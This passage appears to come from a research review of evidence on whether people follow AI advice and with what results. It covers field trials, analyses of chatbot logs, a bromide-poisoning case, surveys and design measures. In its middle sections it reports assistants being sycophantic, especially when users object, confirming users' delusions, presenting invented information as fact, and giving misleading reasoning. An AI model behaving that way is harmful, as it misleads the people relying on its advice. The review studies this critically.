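Akbulut and colleagues found no effect of personalisation on over-reliance, but their test had little to do with relationships. After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI. Ten of the suggestions were supposed to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal, though some are debatable, since people do pick locks with paperclips. On average, the two groups with personalised chatbots accepted 0.12 and 0.17 more of these ten than the group with a non-personalised one, differences well within chance. More importantly, all the groups had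 used a chatbot for five days and took the test only once, so the test can't show whether repeated use causes over-reliance.

### Did people become less comfortable with human advisers?

Akbulut and colleagues also write that, after five days, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but the published statistics don't establish this.

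Participants rated their comfort with each kind of adviser before and after the study, on a 7-point scale. After adjusting for the earlier ratings, the researchers found that comfort at the end of the study was 1.26 points lower with acquaintances than with the chatbot, 0.62 lower with friends and 0.66 lower with experts. The paper doesn't give the averages needed to tell whether comfort with people changed during the study.

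Suppose someone rates their comfort with asking a friend and with asking a chatbot at 5 out of 7 each. Five days later, their rating is still 5 for the friend but 5.6 for the chatbot. The 0.6-point gap is almost the figure reported for friends, even though the person is as comfortable asking the friend as before.

The wording of the question about chatbots also changed, from "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, before the five days of use to the chatbot the person had just used afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues had a similar change of wording in their own study and decided that the two questions did not measure the same thing.

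Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because every group used AI. Participants spent the week thinking about people who had hurt them or worn them out, which might make anyone less keen to confide in others. A group that wrote about the same topics without a chatbot would have helped to show whether the chatbot or the topics caused any fall.

The paper does report before-and-after changes in what people consider acceptable. Their ratings of how acceptable it is to share intimate information with AI rose by 0.74 points, and their ratings for seeking advice from it rose by 0.17. Ibrahim and colleagues provide firmer evidence on whom people want to ask, because they randomly assigned participants to different kinds of AI. The gap between participants' inclination to consult people close to them and their inclination to consult the AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, with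 a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks.

### From five conversations to months of use

Participants in Jones and colleagues' study had five short conversations in one sitting, and those in Akbulut and colleagues' study had five on set topics. Someone who has used an assistant for a year has had hundreds of conversations, on subjects they chose themselves. They will have caught some of its mistakes and may have heard about others from friends or the news.

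Most conversations with an assistant aren't about serious decisions. Suppose a person asks five serious health questions a year, and the assistant is wrong 10% of the time. Even if every mistake came to light, they would have a 59% chance of seeing none in a year. If only a third of mistakes came to light, the chance would be 84%. Telling a 90% accurate assistant from a 95% accurate one would take far longer, since 20 questions, four years' worth, would produce an average of two mistakes from the first and one from the second. By then the developer may have replaced the model the person was learning about.

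People may keep using an assistant they know makes mistakes because it helps them get things done, so continued use doesn't prove that they have found its advice reliable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study of ongoing use, found that feeling able to do more had a greater influence on whether people kept using AI than errors did.

Trust can also rise and fall gradually. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), it declined slightly as people saw a series of misleading AI explanations and recovered after they saw several sound ones in a row, though most people's overall trust stayed the same.

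Over months of real use, people can check an assistant's advice against that of other advisers, a source of correction that these experiments left out. Someone who asks an assistant about a symptom and sees a doctor the same week can compare the two answers, and over several illnesses may learn where the assistant tends to go wrong. People who use AI because they can't afford a doctor can rarely make that comparison, so they have the least chance to find out when its advice is bad.

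## Whether people act on the advice, and what happens to them

Most experiments on AI advice don't follow up with participants after the session. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again two to three weeks later and asked what they had done. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

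In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. Eight versions were about a problem in the area the participant had picked, and the ninth, the control, was about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up.

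Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby.

### What the 16-point gap means

The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure how readily people follow an assistant's advice, because the two groups got advice about different things. GPT-4o might tell someone who sleeps badly to leave their phone in the kitchen overnight, which costs nothing, but tell a keen photographer to try a new lens. People with a problem also have more reason to act than people chatting about a pastime, and the chats about problems gave participants more suggestions to choose from.

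The number of suggestions matters because the researchers analysed whether people followed the advice as a yes-or-no question. Someone who tried one suggestion out of five could truthfully answer yes. If people had a 25% chance of trying each of five suggestions, independently of the others, 76% would try at least one. The headline figure could therefore be accurate even if people ignored most of the assistant's suggestions.

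Nobody checked what participants had done. Some may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to, a risk that Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. The rates by topic were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the headline figure of 75.6%, so the two calculations must cover different sets of people. Perhaps the headline figure leaves out those who said they had received no advice.

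Even honest reports would measure how much people relied on the advice, not whether it changed their choices, because there was no comparison group of people who thought about a personal problem without an assistant and then reported what they did. Maier and colleagues' donation experiment did include people who received no advice, and it found no clear effect of advice on what people gave.

One result suggests that some of the advice changed what people did. Participants were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, and they probably hadn't already planned to do those things. But the association was modest, and the researchers didn't assign surprising advice at random.

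### Serious problems, high stakes and personal details

Luettgau and colleagues had a language model rate the stakes of the main advice in each chat, based on how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high. The researchers conclude that people don't adjust their reliance on advice to its possible consequences.

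That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimate suggests that people follow the advice less as the stakes rise, and its 95% interval only just includes zero. Very high stakes were also rare, and the researchers left the seven people in the top band out of their chart because there were so few.

Even a steady rate wouldn't prove recklessness, because the ratings covered the size of the consequences and not whether the advice was wise. Advice to see a doctor about chest pain, or to speak to a lawyer before resigning, may have large consequences and still be the advice most worth following.

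The severity of the problem made more difference. People were most likely to follow advice on problems of moderate severity and least likely to follow it on the most severe ones, though 62% still did. Three weeks may be too short to act on advice about a failing marriage or a serious illness.

In half of the chats about problems, GPT-4o was given the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. This personalisation raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This comparison is less prone to bias than the one with the hobby group, because the researchers assigned the information at random and both groups discussed the same kinds of problem, so poor memory should affect both about equally. The gain is small, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 8 percentage points. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, willingness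 to act on the advice also rose somewhat faster when the chatbot had a detailed profile of the user, but the trial measured intentions rather than reported actions.

Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation could have a larger effect in ordinary use, because an assistant that remembers months of conversations has far more information about someone than a questionnaire provides. Instructing the AI to give concrete steps, or to follow safe therapeutic practice, made no clear difference to whether people followed its advice.

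### Harmful answers

To protect participants, the researchers trained a smaller model to check every reply before anyone saw it. When the smaller model flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote a new one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one of these replies.

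The true rate may be higher, because this count includes only what the filter caught. In tests, the filter correctly classified replies as safe or harmful 96% of the time, but those tests left out moderately harmful replies. The clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors who supplied the training examples often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, so the standard for harm is uncertain.

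Nobody received the replies the filter caught, so the trial can't show what people would have done with them. Participants mostly brought everyday problems, and Luettgau and colleagues say the study doesn't test whether the model gives accurate technical advice on subjects such as medicine or law.

### Did people feel better?

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, by roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Talking about a problem may have lowered people's mood, or talking about a hobby may have raised it. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

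Personalisation had a small benefit here too. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had information about them scored 0.05 higher than those whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who didn't, and the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. The advice may not have caused the difference, because someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better three weeks later, whatever the suggestion was.

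In the trial, one chat with an AI about a personal problem did no more for well-being than one chat about gardening or football. Everyone talked to an AI, so the trial didn't test whether personal advice is better than no conversation at all. A 20-minute conversation was also unlikely to change the score much, because the score covered many parts of life that a single suggestion would hardly affect. Well-being after three weeks is a poor measure of some good advice. Someone who leaves a bad job may be anxious for months before the decision benefits them, and advice to have a mole examined can save a life without improving the person's mood.

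### What people hand over to an assistant

Researchers paid the trial's participants to discuss a problem, but AI developers have records of what people ask on their own initiative. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Several of the study's researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because letting someone else decide isn't harmful in itself, as when a patient defers to a good doctor.

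To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe conversations.

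Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or presented invented information as fact, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate and severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software.

In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three to four hours before sending. People seemed to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Some of these exchanges had more than 100 messages.

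The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Some people had sent a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values, and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the assistant. But mistakes by the rating model could also make the figures too high. Wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%.

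In a separate set of conversations that users sent to Anthropic as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the models changed or different people began sending feedback.

### Requests for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines requests for advice more directly. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user. A model then identified about 38,000 of the remaining conversations, or 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

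Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, as judged by another Claude model, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was also sycophantic more often when the user objected to something it had said (18%) than when they didn't (9%). People objected most often in conversations about relationships, which may partly explain the higher rate there.

Some people told Claude that they were asking it because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. They asked about topics such as medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. In 22% of the conversations, people said they had also looked for help from friends, professionals or websites. Others may have done this without saying so.

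Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a Stanford University group's automated analysis of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. More than half involved giving Claude a task that would affect other people or be hard to undo. But the person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. These figures include work tasks, so they may not hold for someone writing to a partner.

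### What chat logs cannot show

Anthropic's researchers say that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether to take a job in another city. Claude lists the arguments on each side and suggests that she take it, and she thanks it and leaves. The transcript would be the same whether she had already accepted the job, later turned it down after talking to her sister, or took it because of Claude's advice.

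Chat logs usually don't show how a decision turned out either. Someone who moves to the new city has little reason to reopen an old chat and report whether they are happy or miserable there.

Automated analysis adds uncertainty. The Stanford group and the other outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations, so they had to test their questions on a public collection of chats first. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on those chats produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. All of these studies also cover only one company's users, who may differ from other AI users.

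### A case of bromide poisoning

Medical case reports describe both a person's decision and its result, which chat logs rarely do. The best-known case report on AI advice is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hearing and seeing things that weren't there, and he tried to escape the hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper limit. Doctors treated him with fluids and an antipsychotic, and he recovered over three weeks.

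Once he had improved, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The poisoning is well established because a laboratory measured the bromide. It is much less certain what ChatGPT told him, since his doctors never saw the conversation. He said he had read in it that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

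The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride could be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that the model could give such an answer, but not that the man received the same one or that he had told ChatGPT he was going to eat the substitute.

It is also unclear how much the advice changed what the man did. He had decided to give up chloride before he asked, so ChatGPT may only have suggested what to replace it with. A doctor or dietitian would almost certainly have asked why he wanted a replacement, though, and that question might have prevented the poisoning.

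In another case, a man ignored at least one piece of good advice from a chatbot. *Consumers turn to AI in UK's information vacuum* retells a BBC report about the man, whose chatbot led him to expect more than £5 million from a film about his story. The chatbot also advised him to talk to Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with legal and money problems. He cancelled his appointment because he was sure the chatbot had already told him everything he needed. He later suffered a breakdown, but he had other mental health problems, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. The case shows how a sensible referral can fail when the rest of the conversation has convinced someone they don't need it.

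### Surveys of harm

Surveys reach far more people than case reports, but companies with an interest in the answer have paid for most of them.

Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) uses a July 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults by the polling company Opinium. Of the 837 who had asked AI for personal advice, 23% said that wrong advice had caused them "a real problem". The most common problem was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by financial losses (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%). Uswitch is a British price-comparison service, so it presumably gains when people compare products on its site instead of through a chatbot.

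The headline's five million comes from applying these answers to the whole adult population. The estimate that 1.3 million people lost money is based on about 48 respondents, who weren't asked how much they had lost. Uswitch doesn't report asking whether the advice had ever solved a problem.

A 2025 poll for Pearl.com produced the widely repeated finding that 19% lost $100 or more by following AI's financial advice, but it is unclear whom that figure describes. Kessel's (2025) headline, *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, applies it to people who took such advice, while a summary of the article applies it to all Americans. Pearl also sells an AI service backed by human experts (*Americans Are Ready to Sue AI*), so it benefits if people distrust ordinary chatbots.

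According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), only 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI. The 19% who lost money could be a share of all respondents, in which case almost everyone who acted on the advice lost money, or a share of those who acted, in which case about 4% of all respondents did. The poll's summary also reports that 21% were buying cryptocurrencies on AI's suggestion. That is more than the share who had acted on any financial advice from AI, so either the percentages have different bases or people answered inconsistently. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and the poll didn't ask how they had lost the money.

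### Surveys of benefit

When polls ask about benefits, many people report them. El Issa and Renter, in *Data*, report a June 2026 survey for NerdWallet, a personal-finance site that earns money from the companies whose products it features. Among Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 39% said the most recent advice they followed had improved their finances, 29% said it had hurt them and 32% said it had made no difference. Only about 134 people answered this question, so the gap between 39% and 29% could be due to chance.

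Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance* cites a poll by the credit-monitoring company Credit Karma in which 80% of people who ask AI for financial advice said it had improved their finances. In the same poll, 52% said they had made a poor decision or a mistake because of it. At least 32% must have said both. Someone who has asked many questions could easily have had both experiences, so neither figure alone can measure whether AI advice helps.

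| Poll | Who the figures cover | Reported harm | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uswitch | UK adults who had asked AI for personal advice | About 6% lost money | None given |
| Pearl.com | Either all US adults polled or only those who took the advice | 19% lost $100 or more | None given |
| El Issa and Renter | US adults who had acted on AI financial advice | 29% | 39% |
| Credit Karma | People who ask AI for financial advice | 52% made a mistake | 80% |

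Michigan Public reports that in the JD Power survey, more than a third of people who had used AI for their finances said it helped them make smarter decisions. About the same share of people said this about their bank's advice. Few polls offer such a comparison, though people who take a bank's advice may have different problems from those who use AI.

Some benefits of asking AI for advice have little to do with whether the advice is correct. In the Uswitch survey, 21% of people who had asked AI for personal advice said they now confided in friends and family more, 16% said they did so less, and most reported no change. Asking a chatbot first may help some people find the words for a conversation they had been avoiding.

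Patients in Cao and colleagues' diary study also used AI to negotiate decisions with their clinicians, and the researchers conclude that it gave patients more power in those relationships. A patient who can say why a treatment worries them may get one that suits them better. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers told participants at the start that AI was no replacement for medical care, which may have made them more careful than most users.

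Many people outside such studies also see a professional after asking AI about their health. TribLive reports that in KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other professional, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Some of those who didn't follow up may have had minor complaints and correctly learned that they could wait.

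Benefits measured against a control group are harder to find. The clearest example involving money is still Chak and colleagues' experiment on loan repayments, which tested an automated calculator that was always right.

### Why neither cases nor surveys give a rate of harm

Case reports can't show how often AI advice harms people, because they don't record how many people received it. Hundreds of millions of people ask AI about their health, and a journal publishes a bromide poisoning because it is unusual. Doctors don't write up the man who asked about bromide, learned that it was toxic and kept using salt, or the far more common patient who put off an appointment by a month.

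The first number is also uncertain because people get worse for many reasons. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety between the chat and the follow-up, and the share was about the same among those who had talked about their hobbies. If any of those who got worse had discussed a painful problem with a chatbot on their own, the chatbot might have looked like the cause. Psychiatrists have the same difficulty with reports of delusions after heavy chatbot use. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis, but say it remains unclear how often chatbots trigger new illness and how often they worsen an existing one.

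Surveys have a known number of respondents, but they rely on those respondents to judge what the advice caused. Someone who lost $100 on a share that AI recommended might have lost $300 on a friend's tip. Someone whose savings grew after they followed a chatbot's plan may have gained because the market rose. Controlled trials show that counting bad results alone can be misleading. In Bean and colleagues' trial, most people with an assistant chose the wrong level of care, but so did most people without one.

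People also can't report harm they never discover. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* describes a hypothetical woman, Suzy, who follows an AI assistant's retirement plan. The plan doesn't take into account that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which could change when she should claim her pension. It also leaves out the increase in health insurance premiums that moving her savings would cause two years later. If a pollster asked her a month after she followed the plan, she might well say that the advice had helped.

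Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they ask Claude for guidance. Researchers could then find out what people did and how it turned out, which they can't learn from transcripts. To find out what the advice changed for someone planning retirement, for example, they would still need to compare that person with similar people who planned without Claude's advice.

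## Ways to make people rely on good advice and reject bad advice

A warning that makes people trust an assistant less can also make their decisions worse. Suppose someone is right half the time and, when the assistant disagrees, switches to its answer 75% of the time, whether or not it is right. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, a warning that cuts the switching rate to 50% lowers the person's accuracy from 72.5% to 65%. If the assistant is right only 40% of the time, the same warning raises their accuracy from 42.5% to 45%.

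A measure helps with both good and bad advice only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Many studies of possible measures don't test this.

### An experiment on four biases

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies how people make decisions, compared several ways of offering advice in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In August 2025, it gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of short scenarios and recorded their hypothetical choices.

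One group had no AI. A second could click to consult an assistant called Pip, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering, which BIT calls showing the advice by default. The fourth also had to message Pip, but BIT told this version to ask questions that prompt reflection instead of giving answers.

Each scenario tested a well-known bias and came in two versions:

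- The decoy effect makes an option look better when a plainly worse one stands beside it. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online bundle for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125.
- The sunk cost bias makes people stick with something because they have already paid for it. People had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard of a better, free room at the library. Half had paid $300 that they couldn't get back, and half had paid $30.
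- Outcome bias is judging a decision only by how it turned out. People imagined driving a taxi to the airport by a route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. Half learned that the passenger had caught the flight and half that the passenger had missed it, and all chose a route for the next trip.
- Anchoring pulls an estimate towards a number the person has just seen. People said whether daily births in the US were above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the true figure.

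The table shows how far answers differed between the two versions, using BIT's published estimates. A larger number means a stronger bias.

| | No AI | AI on request | Message required | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: drop in share choosing the $59 option | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk cost: rise in share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
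| Outcome bias: rise in share choosing the slower-to-arrive route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: gap between median estimates | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births or fewer | 20,000 births |

Requiring people to message the assistant, Pip, substantially reduced three of the biases but tripled the decoy effect. When BIT tried the decoy question on Pip, it correctly explained that the print-only option was there to push people towards the bundle. It then called the bundle "the most logical choice" on a direct comparison, which is the comparison a decoy is meant to prompt. When there was no decoy, Pip sometimes warned that the $125 price was an anchor and steered people to the cheaper option, which BIT considers a misuse of the concept. Pip's poor reasons therefore pushed people who saw the decoy towards the bundle and those who didn't towards the cheaper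 option.

The anchoring result probably arose because people no longer had to guess. The true figure is about 9,900 births a day, and a language model can supply a number close to that. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the AI improved anyone's reasoning.

AI on request clearly reduced only anchoring, and the reflective version did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. It did make people more consistent when they judged whether it is right to kill one person to save five, first by switching a train's track and then by pushing someone off a bridge. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because the two acts may differ morally. When BIT took Pip away and set new decoy and sunk cost questions, the groups did about equally well, so there was no sign that using Pip had taught people to avoid these biases.

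The reflective version also took the median participant almost ten minutes, compared with six minutes without AI, and only 65% of those who started it finished, compared with 94% without AI. The version that gave answers took about as long, and 70% finished. Part of the delay came from waiting up to ten seconds for each reply. A company would be reluctant to add a feature that made so many users leave.

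The dropouts also make the results less certain. People who finished tended to be younger and better off than those who left, and may have been more patient. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, some effects could shrink greatly or reverse.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

The simplest measure is a one-line warning that the AI can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students, who chose between two diagnoses and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

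The title states the result with more certainty than the data support. The 95% interval is wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice a weight of only 0.15, so they had little trust for a warning to reduce. Because Kıyak and colleagues deliberately made every case ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether the advice students rejected was wrong.

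More detailed warnings reduce trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) assigned 500 Americans to see example health chats with either the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath them or a set of cards beforehand. Each card described one risk of language models and gave an example of a faulty reply. People who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the others. Cards about health risks lowered trust further. The cards had the largest effect on people who knew least about AI, who had trusted it most.

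Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use AI, but found no such effect. Everyone saw the same example chats, and nobody had to tell good advice from bad, so the cards may have lowered trust in both equally. The cards also take several minutes to read, which is a long time for someone with a simple question about a rash.

People may respond more to the advice than to the warning attached to it. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, about 88% said they would seek a second opinion after reading that heartburn is never dangerous, in an answer with a disclaimer. About as many said so after reading a wrong answer about a rash, even though that answer had no disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that people stop noticing a disclaimer they see on every reply, or take it as a sign that the system is honest.

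Disclaimers have almost vanished from AI answers to medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive language models on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, thinks companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use.

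### Showing how sure the assistant is

Unlike a fixed warning, a statement of confidence can vary from answer to answer. If it were accurate, people could use it to decide which answers to check.

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Many participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. They rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers at 3.62, so people mostly thought the answers were right even when the chatbot's confidence was shown as low.

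Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment can't show how much an accurate signal would help. Their interviews with eight users suggest that the effect was weak partly because people interpreted the scores differently. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right, while others thought that 85% of the answer was right or that it was an 85% match to its source. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

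Other ways of showing a model's uncertainty can backfire too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking how uncertain the model was about individual words made people agree with it more. Another format, called relation-level uncertainty, made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. A single uncertainty rating for the model's whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

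Plain wording has done somewhat better. Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" gave people a more accurate idea of which answers to believe, though their own answers didn't improve. Users lose the comfort of a definite reply. Training may also discourage such phrases, since *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident replies whether or not they are correct. A company that displays high confidence also risks losing users. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said he would be "very mad" if such an answer turned out wrong and would probably stop using AI.

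### Deciding before seeing the advice

Before chatbots became common, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied designs that make people think before they accept a computer's advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that these designs may reduce over-reliance but require more effort. Users also tend to rate them less favourably, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

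More recent evidence is less encouraging. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The test compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behavior, and that extra effort can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

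Committing to an answer first may also make people too attached to it. Medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial answered first and rarely switched, but many participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments gave up correct answers even though they had also answered first. Neither study shows the effect of committing first, because neither included a group that saw the advice before answering.

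The value of a pause must depend on the decision. *Who Does What?* (2026) advises designers to consider whether their users need more friction or less. Someone thinking of leaving a partner loses little by first writing down their own reasons, but a person with a sudden headache may lose important time by doing the same. If they don't know what the headache could mean, there is also no reason to protect their first answer from the AI's influence.

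### Asking for missing facts

Doctors learn much of what they need by asking questions, and AI assistants can ask them too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

In *SymptomAI*, versions of the agent that asked follow-up questions identified the causes of symptoms more accurately than one that let the user lead. Whether the agent worked through standard questions or chose its own made little difference. In Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants rated an assistant that asked for context first as more helpful than an ordinary one, and they valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns.

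But better answers don't guarantee better decisions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant to plan everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one sound plan and two that each broke a stated requirement. In one flawed plan, the lock would arrive in two weeks when the person needed it within one.

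| Share of plans people accepted unchanged | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time reading each plan, 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others. They accepted more plans, both sound and flawed, and were hardly any better at telling the two apart.

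Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the right response is to accept a sound plan and to ask for changes to a flawed one. In the experiment, where two-thirds of the plans were flawed, the questions reduced the share of right responses from 61% to about 57%. If 90% of the plans had been sound and people had behaved the same way, the questions would have raised that share from 61% to 73%. This calculation is rough because some people asked for changes to a sound plan as a matter of taste.

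Zheng and colleagues also found that people accepted 60% of flawed plans when the flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. People may assume that the assistant has dealt with part of a problem properly because they have just discussed it. A patient who has answered several questions about a headache could assume that the assistant has assessed it properly, even if none of the questions was about how suddenly it started.

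Companies have less reason to resist this measure than any of the others, because users like it. However, longer conversations cost more to run, and people in a hurry may give up before they get an answer.

### Clearer answers and less flattery

People in Bean and colleagues' trial saw several possible conditions and could barely tell which were right. One remedy is to open with a single recommendation, such as going to the emergency department now, and list the other possibilities after it. *CARE-Bench* compares a reply full of mixed signals to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many unimportant warnings start to ignore them.

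None of these studies compared a single recommendation with a list, so the case for a single recommendation is an inference. Giving only one saves the reader time, but it also gives them less reason to doubt the recommendation if it is wrong. A company may also prefer a list because it is harder to prove wrong. For questions such as whether to leave a partner, an assistant that has heard only one side seldom has grounds for a single answer.

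Making assistants less sycophantic might change what people ask them as well as the answers people get. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longer study of sycophantic AI. Those who had used sycophantic or biased models more often asked them for judgements on subjective personal questions.

Making an assistant disagree more often helps little unless it disagrees mainly with users who are in the wrong. Suppose an assistant sides with 95% of users who are in the right and 51% of those who are in the wrong. Someone who started at even odds could be 65% sure of being right when it agreed. If the developer cut the 51% to 20%, that would rise to 83%. If the developer cut both shares, people who had behaved well would hear more undeserved criticism. Either change could drive users away, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were less keen to return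 to a disapproving assistant.

### Links to sources and referral to a person

Links to sources let people check an answer, if they open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also evidence that citations can raise trust even when the source doesn't support the claim. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each saw one plan that contradicted its attached source, and only one person identified the error.

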